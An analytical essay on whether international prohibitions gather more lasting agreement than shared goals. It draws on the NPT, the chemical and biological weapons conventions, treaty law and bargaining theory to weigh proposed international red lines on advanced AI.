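# International prohibitions and shared goals: which gather lasting agreement, and what this means for limits on advanced AI

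## Prohibitions, goals and how to compare them

Most promises that governments make in international agreements are either prohibitions, such as bans on making nerve gas or torturing prisoners, or goals, such as schooling for every child or a stable climate. A common view is that governments agree more readily to prohibitions and keep to them longer. A century of treaties provides a good deal of evidence on whether that is true. This matters now because governments have to decide what, if anything, to agree about artificial intelligence.

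In September 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, applied this view to AI. He was helping to launch a campaign for international "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would forbid outright. Governments that do not yet agree on what they want from AI, he told reporters, "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (The Verge, *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*). A year later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect called for something narrower in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

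Segerie's remark, taken literally, is an exhortation, but the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has a version that can be checked against history. It says red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), cites earlier agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

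The idea that prohibitions gather more lasting agreement than shared goals contains two claims. The first is that a ban will attract more signatures than a shared aim. The second is that the agreement will last, which does not follow from the first, since a rule can be easy to sign because it requires no sacrifice, and then be abandoned the first time it does. Both claims assume that the form of the rule explains the outcome. If a ban succeeded because industry had a cheap replacement for the banned thing, the lesson for AI would be to look for replacements, and the wording of the rule would matter much less.

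### Two kinds of clause

A prohibition is a rule that a state keeps by not doing a named thing. A positive goal is a rule or pledge that a state can keep only by bringing about a result or providing something. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine a government that does nothing about the matter. Such a government complies with a ban on making anthrax weapons but breaches a duty to provide primary schools.

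The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, contains both a prohibition and a goal. Under the prohibition, in Article II, every member without nuclear weapons undertakes not to make them or receive them "from any transferor whatsoever". A country with no bomb programme can comply by carrying on as before. Article VI, which the UNODA paper *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) quotes in full, sets a goal that requires governments to act. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament.

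It therefore makes more sense to classify the NPT, like most treaties of any size, clause by clause than to label the whole treaty a ban or a goal. The first article of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains both. In its first paragraph, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. In the second, each member undertakes to destroy the ones it has. A country with no chemical weapons satisfied both paragraphs on the day it joined, but the countries with the largest stocks needed decades and special plants to satisfy the second.

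Some clauses are still hard to sort. A limit on carbon dioxide emissions is worded like a ban, but it belongs with the goals. A government could in principle comply just by abstaining, but nearly everything in a modern economy emits carbon dioxide, so in practice a country stays under the limit by building other sources of energy.

AI red lines have the same problem. Governments can keep a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI by not handing them over. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* reports another of the campaign's examples, a ban on creating AI that humans cannot override and shut down. A government can keep that ban by permitting no advanced AI, but if it permits any, it has to make sure that someone has engineered a way to override the AI and shut it down that works. The history of prohibitions is probably much better evidence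 about the nuclear launch ban than about the ban on AI that humans cannot shut down.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Counting the states behind a rule requires knowing when a state is behind it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the law on this. Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, this takes a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Governments then sign, but for most major treaties signing does not yet bind them. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes this kind of signature as an expression of willingness to continue the process. Its only legal effect is that the signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

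A state formally consents to a treaty's obligations by ratifying it, usually after it has had time to get approval at home. A state that has not signed can "accede" instead, with the same effect. The treaty enters into force only when it meets its own conditions, typically a fixed number of ratifications, and sometimes ratification by a particular group of states. From then on, the parties must carry it out in good faith. Other states have no obligations under it, although a rule in it can bind them separately if it becomes customary international law.

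A state can also limit its commitment when it joins a treaty by entering a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. Some treaties forbid reservations, and no state may enter one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Within those limits, two members of the same treaty may have accepted noticeably different obligations.

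States can usually leave a treaty as well. Most that withdraw do so under a clause in the treaty. Under the United Nations convention, states may not leave a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one party gives the others grounds to suspend the treaty in response, so members of an ordinary arms treaty can threaten to stop complying if another member cheats. This does not apply to provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character.

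Many international texts do not go through these steps. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, governments often deliberately call a text a "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to create binding obligations, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration. Adding a declaration's endorsements to a treaty's ratifications as if they were equivalent produces a total with no clear meaning.

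Disarmament talks commonly work by consensus, which, as Ebo and Prizeman explain, means only that nobody formally objects. Any one state can therefore block a proposal, whether it is a prohibition or a goal, and this matters when comparing the two. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva follows this rule and has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. The last treaty it negotiated, the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, was adopted only because Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by vote with India against. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at its negotiating conference, so supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. When one state objects, others that share its view can stay quiet and let it take the blame.

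Consensus can also overstate agreement, because a government may let a text through while "dissociating" itself from parts of it. In July 2025 the United States did this with a UN report on the security of information technology, partly because the report mentioned the Sustainable Development Goals, a clear example of shared positive goals. Two years earlier, a group including China and Russia had complained about a previous report from the same talks because it mentioned human rights and international humanitarian law, and the latter consists largely of prohibitions. Governments object to both sorts of language when it comes from the other side's agenda, so the American objection does little to support the common view.

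### Breadth, compliance and durability

A rule can "work" in several senses. Breadth is how many states accept the rule and which powerful states are among them. Compliance is how closely states' conduct matches the rule. Durability is whether states stay committed and keep complying when doing so harms their interests. A rule can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

Breadth of support is the easiest measure to look up, but also the easiest to misread. In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a full ban, by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, but no nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member that did, and it cast the one vote against. France, which has nuclear weapons, told the General Assembly that the treaty "will not lead to any weapons being dismantled". France is hardly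 a neutral judge, and supporters can reply that the treaty aims to change opinion over a longer period. Still, the vote count doesn't indicate what nuclear-armed states will do.

The wider problem is the selection effect, the error of crediting a treaty with conduct that its members would have shown anyway. Ideally, one would measure depth, which is how far a treaty changes what states do. Depth is hard to observe because nobody can see how states would have acted without the treaty. A long membership list may even be a sign of shallowness, if the drafters got every state to join by requiring nothing of them.

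Prohibitions are especially prone to this error. If 190 states join a ban on a weapon that only ten of them could build, and all ten go on building it, about 95 percent of members comply but the ban has achieved nothing. Compliance is better measured among the ten. Some states can also meet goals without changing anything, as when a country that already schools every child promises to do so. But a goal such as universal schooling requires continuing work and money from every member, so shortfalls appear across the membership, whereas only the few states able to build a weapon can break a ban on it. Raw compliance rates will therefore tend to make bans look more effective than goals, even where both change behaviour equally.

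Failure is also easier to see with a prohibition than with a goal. A state breaks a test ban on the day it sets off a test explosion. Article VI of the NPT sets no deadline beyond "an early date" and no target number of warheads, so its members can argue for half a century about whether anyone has broken it.

The best test of a ban's durability is whether members still comply once they want what it forbids, perhaps because of a war, a rival's advance or a new, cheaper method of production. Many rules are never tested this way. If a ban has stood for fifty years while nobody wanted the forbidden thing, that is weak evidence that it would last under pressure. For AI, this test is likely to be the most important measure, because some governments and companies already see large gains in the systems that a limit would forbid.

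### Setting a ban beside a goal

Comparing how all prohibitions and all goals have fared is a poor test of the claim, because the two groups differ in far more than form. Weapons bans and development targets have different subjects, costs and inspectors, and they arose in different decades. An experimenter would assign the form of each rule at random, which nobody can do with treaties.

A paired comparison partly solves this problem. It compares a ban and a goal from the same treaty or problem area, so fewer other things differ between them. Any difference in breadth, compliance or durability then has fewer possible explanations, and we can list and examine each one.

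The closest pair is non-proliferation and disarmament, the two halves of the NPT, which have the same parties, date and exit clause. However, Article II restrains states that lack nuclear weapons, while the disarmament promise mainly burdens the five that the treaty recognises as having them. If the ban has done better, the reason may simply be that forgoing a weapon is easier than scrapping one. Article I allows a somewhat better comparison. It prohibits the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring the weapons to anyone, so one can compare how the same governments have treated a ban and a goal. This comparison is still imperfect, since a state with a nuclear arsenal has selfish reasons not to share it.

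Ozone and climate are a looser pair. They are separate regimes (the treaties, bodies and expectations that govern states' conduct on one matter), but both deal with gases that mix through a shared atmosphere, and both began with a general framework treaty to which governments later added specific obligations. The ozone rules forbid making and trading certain chemicals, whereas the climate rules centre on results that each country has to achieve. Any difference in how much lasting agreement they gathered might instead be due to how many firms made the product, how much of the economy depended on it, and how soon a substitute arrived.

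The third pair, torture and social rights, comes from human rights law. In both cases a government owes the duty mainly to people on its own territory, and other governments gain little when it complies. Reciprocity between states can therefore explain less of any difference between the two, and money can explain more. Refraining from torture looks free compared with running hospitals, although a state has to train, pay and supervise its police to prevent it.

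Three pairs cannot establish a general law, and anyone who picks pairs knowing their outcomes can support almost any conclusion. The check is to look for counterexamples, meaning prohibitions that failed and shared goals that states met. Such cases are not hard to find. For example, *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990), the article that brought that term into use, already compared the prohibition of drug trafficking with those of piracy and slavery.

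## Reasons to expect wider agreement on prohibitions, and reasons for doubt

There are four main arguments for expecting bans to gather more lasting agreement than goals. They rest on different premises and lead to different predictions about treaties, so one can be wrong while another is right. Stating the predictions before choosing cases leaves less room to pick convenient ones when the outcomes are already known.

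### Different reasons for the same ban

Governments with incompatible values can condemn the same act for different reasons, and to ban it they need to agree only that it is wrong. Pursuing a shared goal requires many choices about what to do and for whom, and their differing values will lead them to disagree about those choices. If this is right, states with different values should find it easier to agree on bans than on shared goals.

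Suppose three states are discussing a ban on cloning human beings. The first has a religious government that believes only God may create a person. The second is secular, and its doctors expect cloned children to be sickly. The third is a one-party state whose officials fear that cloning would disrupt inheritance law. All three can vote for the ban without discussing their reasons. If they tried to design a joint programme to help childless couples, they would have to decide which treatments to fund and whether unmarried couples qualify, and they would soon disagree.

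The legal scholar Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. People settle on a result and a modest reason for it, and leave the deeper principle open. The philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is a related idea. As the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains it, Catholics might support a set of basic constitutional principles because of natural law, while secular humanists support much the same principles on other grounds. Sunstein points out that Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particular cases can still agree on abstractions, while he himself was more interested in how people who disagree about abstractions can still agree on cases.

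Neither idea is specifically about bans. One of Sunstein's examples is the protection of endangered species, which some people support out of duty to nature, others for the sake of stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Protecting a species usually takes land, wardens and money, so it is at least partly a goal. In Sunstein's account, agreement is easy because the thing agreed on is specific, and the goal "vaccinate every child against measles" is more specific than the ban "never act inhumanely". The argument therefore favours bans only to the extent that they tend to be more specific than goals.

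The deeper disagreements also return when someone has to decide what the ban covers. Sunstein observes that people know murder is wrong but still disagree about abortion. The three states would have the same trouble if a laboratory cloned embryos for research and never implanted them. The religious government would call that a breach, while the secular one might be funding the laboratory. In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein describes agreement on abstract wording as crucial to making constitutions, and agreement on particular practices as crucial to living under them. Treaty-making looks more like making a constitution, so many states might well sign the same words and then disagree about their meaning.

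If this argument is right, members of successful bans should give noticeably different reasons for joining, and their disputes should mostly be about the bans' definitions. Specific goals should also do about as well as specific bans.

### Why "none" may be easier to settle on than "some"

Negotiators who could live with any of several outcomes still have to settle on one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) argues that they stop where each expects the other to stop giving way. These expectations tend to meet at an outcome that stands out, called a focal point, such as an even split or a boundary along a river. Two people who have to divide $100 without talking can agree by both choosing $50. A negotiator who lowers a demand from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm there, but at 49 the other side will expect further concessions. Schelling's experiments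 were informal, but *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that other researchers have since widely replicated the early results.

The argument for bans adds the premise that "none" stands out from every amount, while most amounts look much like their neighbours. Schelling's example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. The two sides could in principle have arrived at a rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces, or only after a warning. Some of those rules might have been fairer, but enemies who were not negotiating had no way to guess which one the other side had in mind. A rule of "no gas" avoided that problem. Schelling thought the same about the Korean War, in which the line that held was between atomic weapons and all others. A limit on the size of atomic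 bombs would have been much harder to keep.

This is also a reason for bans to last. Schelling suggests that an enemy may accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break such a rule, because once it is gone the two sides may not find another in time. A ban that survives for this reason could hold for decades and then collapse all at once.

It is less clear how much of this applies to treaties. Diplomats can negotiate for years and define their terms in detail, and Schelling expected focal points to have less force, though still some, once people can talk. Numbers other than zero can also stand out. By 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed to aim at cutting strategic arsenals by half, to about 6,000 warheads each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification*. Half was focal enough for them, even though it left both sides with weapons. Some bans also have no natural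 boundary. A limit on recursive self-improvement, for example, would require negotiators to agree on how much of the work of building the next AI the current one may do.

If Schelling's reasoning is right, bans should last longer when they follow a difference in kind that everyone can see, and erode when they set a limit partway along a scale. Goals with a conspicuous number should do better than goals without one.

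### Who has to pay

Every government can refrain from torture at the same time, without waiting for the others or using up anything they need. But if governments agree on a goal, such as a school place for every child, they still have to decide which countries will pay, how much, and for whose children, and each gains if the others pay more. A ban seems to avoid that second negotiation, so it should be quicker to agree on and cause less resentment afterwards.

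Philosophers draw a similar line between perfect and imperfect duties, a distinction best known from Immanuel Kant. Duties to refrain from acts such as lying are usually perfect, which means they leave no latitude and it is clear what a person must do. Duties to help are usually imperfect, which means people may choose whom to help and how much. We can therefore blame someone for telling a particular lie, but seldom for passing over a particular charity.

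But the match is only rough. Repaying a debt requires action, yet it is a perfect duty because the sum and the creditor are fixed. Governments can make a goal similarly definite by giving each state a share, as the United Nations does when it assesses its members' dues. Even when states argue over their shares, there are focal points. Schelling remarks that a committee dividing up costs is already constrained by whether its instructions use the word "dues" or "taxes".

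Bans raise a similar problem, because abstaining may deprive one state of its best weapon while requiring no sacrifice from another. If a weapon is most useful against those who have given it up, each state would also prefer to keep a few while the others abstain. States' ability to abstain together does not give any of them a reason to do so. Someone must also pay for any inspectors the ban requires.

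So when talks about goals fail, we should expect the dispute to be mostly about how much each state contributes. Goals that come with an accepted formula for dividing the burden should do much better than goals without one. Bans should run into similar disputes when the burden of abstaining falls on a few states.

### Catching a cheat

In late 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were about to ban a class of missiles, those with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,000 miles, in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. An earlier American draft would only have reduced their number to a specified level. The new draft eliminated them and tailored verification to that outcome, according to a presidential statement of that September from the Reagan Library (1987). Secretary of State George Shultz reasoned that a total ban would be easier to police than an agreed number, the Los Angeles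 Times reported. An inspector can show that a ban has been broken by finding one missile, without having to know how many others there are, as a ceiling would require. If states keep rules partly because they fear exposure, bans should see less cheating than ceilings.

An invented example shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose a treaty allows each state 100 missiles, and estimates of a rival's total follow a bell curve with a typical error (standard deviation) of 15. The monitors accept at most a 5 percent chance of accusing a state that has exactly 100 missiles, so they can accuse a state only when their estimate passes 100 + 1.645 × 15, or about 125. They would then accuse a state that cheats by keeping 110 missiles only about 16 percent of the time.

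Now suppose that the treaty bans the missiles altogether and a state hides one. If inspectors make ten independent visits, each with a 20 percent chance of finding it, the chance that they miss it every time is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so they catch the state about 89 percent of the time. Under the ceiling, a state would need about 143 missiles to run the same risk of being caught.

That comparison slightly favors the ban because it sets ten inspections against a single estimate. If the monitors could average ten independent estimates, their typical error would fall from 15 to about 4.7, and they would catch the state with 110 missiles about 68 percent of the time. In practice the estimates would rarely be independent, because a shed that hides missiles from one satellite pass also hides them from the next.

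A bigger problem is that the result depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent chance of detection per visit. If the banned object is small enough that each visit has only a 1 percent chance of finding it, ten visits would detect the cheating about 10 percent of the time, which is worse than the single estimate under the ceiling. Inspectors would need about 220 visits to get back to 89 percent. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise the object when they see it. If it is dual-use, meaning that it has permitted uses as well as forbidden ones, finding it may not prove a violation.

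The naval treaties between the world wars suggest that what a rule limits matters more than its form. The Washington and London treaties capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that spies and press reports were enough to monitor compliance, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Smaller excesses, like that of the state with 110 missiles, were harder to detect. According to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996), the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20 percent over their announced size.

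Coe and Vaynman also explain why a total ban can be harder to police than a limit. Ten secret nuclear weapons matter far more if the other side has none than if it has a hundred. A state with the skill to build them therefore needs closer monitoring under a total ban than under a limit of a hundred. A breach of the ban may be easier to prove, but it has to be proved sooner.

If this argument is right, bans on large and distinctive objects should have the best record, and ceilings on such objects should also do fairly well. Bans on things that are small or look like civilian goods should do no better than ceilings unless inspections are unusually thorough.

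### Rewording a ban as a goal

All four arguments assume that bans and goals are different, but a competent drafter can turn either into the other. For example, "Give every child a school place" can become "leave no child without a school place", and "Do not torture" can become "ensure that officials treat prisoners humanely". Human rights bodies already combine the two. According to *The Structure of Human Rights* (Phillips 2020), it is almost a mantra among them that each right carries duties to "respect, protect, and fulfil". For torture, this could mean a prohibition on torture by the government and two positive duties, to stop others from torturing people and to provide whatever else it takes to make the right effective.

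This is a good objection to the view that prohibitions gather wider agreement because of their wording. It has less force if we separate prohibitions from goals by asking whether a government can comply by doing nothing, because a government that does nothing leaves children without school places under either wording. But "doing nothing" is hard to define too. If a country already has a weapons programme running and a budget approved, doing nothing means that production continues, so a ban can require as much work from it as a goal would.

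The cases can show whether agreement depends on how a goal is worded or on how much work it requires. If wording matters, goals phrased as bans should win more support than similar goals phrased positively. If the work required matters instead, phrasing should make little difference, and bans should have trouble gaining support wherever members would have to dismantle something.

### Bans on things that states do not want

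A more damaging possibility is that governments mostly ban what they never intended to do. Downs and colleagues made the general form of this argument against scholars they call the managerial school. Those scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties even with little or no punishment, and concluded that enforcement was overrated.

Downs and colleagues reply that a good compliance record may mean only that the treaty was easy to comply with. They imagine a school board member who wants to cut spending and goes to concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears few wrong notes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

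They support this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them together. The deeper the agreed cut, the more a country can gain by cheating, and that gain grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In their example, a cut of 5 percent holds if each side threatens two rounds of retaliation. Even if each threatens to retaliate forever, the largest cut that holds is about 37 percent. So where punishment is weak, the treaties that survive should be shallow.

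Their historical evidence partly supports their argument. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the numbers already built or under construction. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They also cite the economist Scott Barrett, who doubts that the Montreal Protocol on ozone achieved much beyond what states would have done anyway. They concede that the INF Treaty and the later START cuts went deeper, but the Soviet Union was changing so fast by then that nobody can say what it would have built without those treaties.

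The SALT agreements set ceilings, so bans are not the only agreements that can be shallow. The managerial school's explanation of why states break treaties also gives some support to bans. Its members mostly blame vague wording, lack of money or skill, and economic shocks. If they are right, poor governments will miss goals they sincerely want to meet, but they can keep many bans without spending anything. The naval record fits this view poorly, because lack of capacity to build a lighter ship does not explain why a navy would build a cruiser 20 percent too heavy.

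If Downs and colleagues are right, we would expect the most widely accepted bans to cover things that most members never wanted or had already given up, and bans that demand large sacrifices from their members to come with penalties. The best evidence against their view would be a ban that states obeyed for decades, with little threat of punishment, despite strong reasons to break it.

### Inspections and military secrets

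Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms agreements are rare, because a state can always let inspectors in. The problem is that inspections can also reveal a state's military weaknesses. In their model, one state might arm and a second wants to check that it hasn't. Inspections have to be intrusive enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, but limited enough that the second doesn't learn how to defeat the first and then prefer to attack or out-arm it. If the least inspection that would reassure the second state is more than the first can safely allow, no deal is possible, however much both would save by not arming.

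Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended the country's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, though he planned to restart them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping him alive. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman believe that without this dilemma Iraq would have opened up and there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident, given that the American government wanted Saddam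 gone anyway, but they make a good case that the dilemma caused inspections to fail.

Britain had a milder version of the problem in the early 1930s. It opposed the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have needed, partly because inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides eventually got round the problem by agreeing to much narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

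A total ban can be harder to agree on than a partial limit. Because even a few hidden weapons matter under a total ban, it often needs the most intrusive inspections, which states are most likely to refuse. A broader ban can be easier to monitor. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the wars could have outlawed all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that monitors wouldn't have had to tell military lorries from farmers' lorries. No state would have agreed to that. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the same dilemma for modern technology, almost all of which has both civilian and military uses. States want to restrain military competition without losing the civilian benefits.

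According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create an opportunity for arms control. If states sign a ban just after a change of leadership, the fact that it is a ban may therefore have little to do with why they agreed.

Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that verified agreements, whether bans or ceilings, would be common for things that outsiders can see from a distance or that inspectors can check without learning much else. Where the forbidden thing is easy to hide and is kept among military secrets, the theory implies that governments would either fail to agree or sign a ban with no serious inspection.

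## Chemical and biological weapons

In 1972, governments signed a ban on biological weapons that included no serious inspection. Two decades later they banned chemical weapons in nearly the same words, but also created an agency with inspectors. Both treaties grew out of much weaker promises about how armies would fight.

### From gas shells to whole arsenals

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Their *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* applied only to wars in which every country fighting had joined it. The United States did not join, and Britain joined only in August 1907, according to the UK Foreign Office (1907). No army had such a shell yet, and Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because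 they did not expect it to matter.

The ban failed its first test in April 1915, when German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Cylinders are not projectiles, so Germany had arguably kept to the letter of the declaration. Its enemies condemned the attack and then copied it. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) describes how both sides went from hating gas to embracing it. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war and injured around a million more.

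At a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in 1925, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, gives two reasons the proposal failed: states without a chemical industry objected that they would be helpless against neighbours that had one, and delegates could not distinguish chemicals meant for war from the same chemicals meant for trade. A promise not to use gas avoided both problems, since every state could make it at once without closing a factory. The conference took up that promise on 5 June and adopted the final text unanimously on 10 June. Poland persuaded the other delegations to extend the ban to bacteriological warfare.

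Meanwhile the League made little progress on its main disarmament goal, getting its members to reduce their armaments to the lowest level consistent with national security. This contrast supports the view that bans are easier to agree on than goals, although this ban required very little of anyone.

The Geneva Protocol, which had 146 parties in April 2025, forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but lets states develop, make and stockpile them. It implicitly excludes civil wars. The parties bound themselves only towards each other, and many entered reservations saying that they could retaliate if an enemy used such weapons first. As NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains, this made the treaty in effect an agreement not to use them first. Many states have since withdrawn their reservations, but China, India, Israel and the United States are among those that have kept them.

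The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Geneva Protocol. *Prohibiting Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Kelle, 2014) quotes its first article, in which members undertake never "to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. The article does not mention use, which the Protocol already covered. Whether a material is allowed depends on why a state holds it, because a vaccine maker and a weapons maker may need the same anthrax culture.

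The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which entered into force in 1997, applies the same test of purpose to toxic chemicals. It also bans their use as weapons, even in retaliation, and requires members to destroy any chemical weapons they have. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare.

### Two bans, one inspectorate

The biological convention has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), and the chemical one has 193. Israel has signed the chemical convention but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed it. Price and Tannenwald report that several Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. Their complaint was about who would bear the burden of abstaining, a kind of dispute that bans are supposed to avoid.

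The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members submit voluntary reports on their activities. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto action. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the treaty "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

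The Soviet Union helped write the biological convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official records, but it broke the convention on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s, soon after signing, it founded Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons alongside military laboratories. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and for more than a decade outsiders could not prove them wrong. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

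Nearly all members of the Biological Weapons Convention kept the ban, but the raw compliance figures are misleading because most members had never tried to build a biological weapon. The Soviet Union and the United States had the greatest ability to build a biological arsenal. The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades, while the United States had already renounced biological weapons under President Nixon in 1969, before there was a treaty. Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors might have corrected that belief if the Soviet Union had been willing to trust them.

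In 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years, largely because Russia refused to open its military laboratories and demanded wide access to Western ones. This is the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The chemical convention has much more machinery. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague with several hundred staff, runs it in roughly this order:

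1. A new member declares its weapons, its former weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals.
2. Inspectors check the declaration on site and watch the destruction of the weapons.
3. They then make routine visits to civilian plants, most often to those handling the most dangerous chemicals.
4. Any member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may cover sensitive equipment and bargain over access for several days.

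Eight members declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017. The United States finished destroying its own, the last remaining declared stockpile in the world, on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

That is a deep change in what states possess, though the treaty was not its only cause. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The duty to destroy stockpiles is also the closest thing the convention has to a positive goal, and Russia needed foreign money to carry it out. Members were late in fulfilling this duty, but inspectors' ability to count the tonnes helped them complete it.

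Inspectors have had less success with weapons that members did not declare. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia completed its destruction programme, someone used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Yet no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, in Russia or anywhere else. A member that did would risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, and might well face a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

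Kelle notes that governments could not agree on verification when they drafted the 1972 biological ban, and that the better political climate of the late 1980s made it possible for chemical weapons. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because a chemical arsenal runs to thousands of tonnes, while a biological one can be regrown from a small sample in equipment that also makes medicines. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification of the biological ban may be impossible.

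CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) defends the weaker treaty, giving it a major part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared. That may be right, but governments with nuclear weapons or good conventional ones also had little reason to want a weapon that might infect their own troops. Nobody has found a good way to separate the two explanations.

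### A taboo, or a poor weapon?

The political scientist Richard Price thinks historical accident did much to make people regard gas as uniquely shameful. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) and in his work with Tannenwald, he traces this attitude to the Hague declaration. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets. They frightened the public so much that governments came under pressure to ban gas.

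At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban on using it first anyway. France never ratified the resulting treaty because of the treaty's rules on submarines, so the ban never took effect. But delegates in Geneva borrowed its wording in 1925. At each step, supporters could say they were only restating what civilised nations had already agreed. On this account, the 1899 ban still mattered decades later, even though it had required almost nothing of its signatories at the time.

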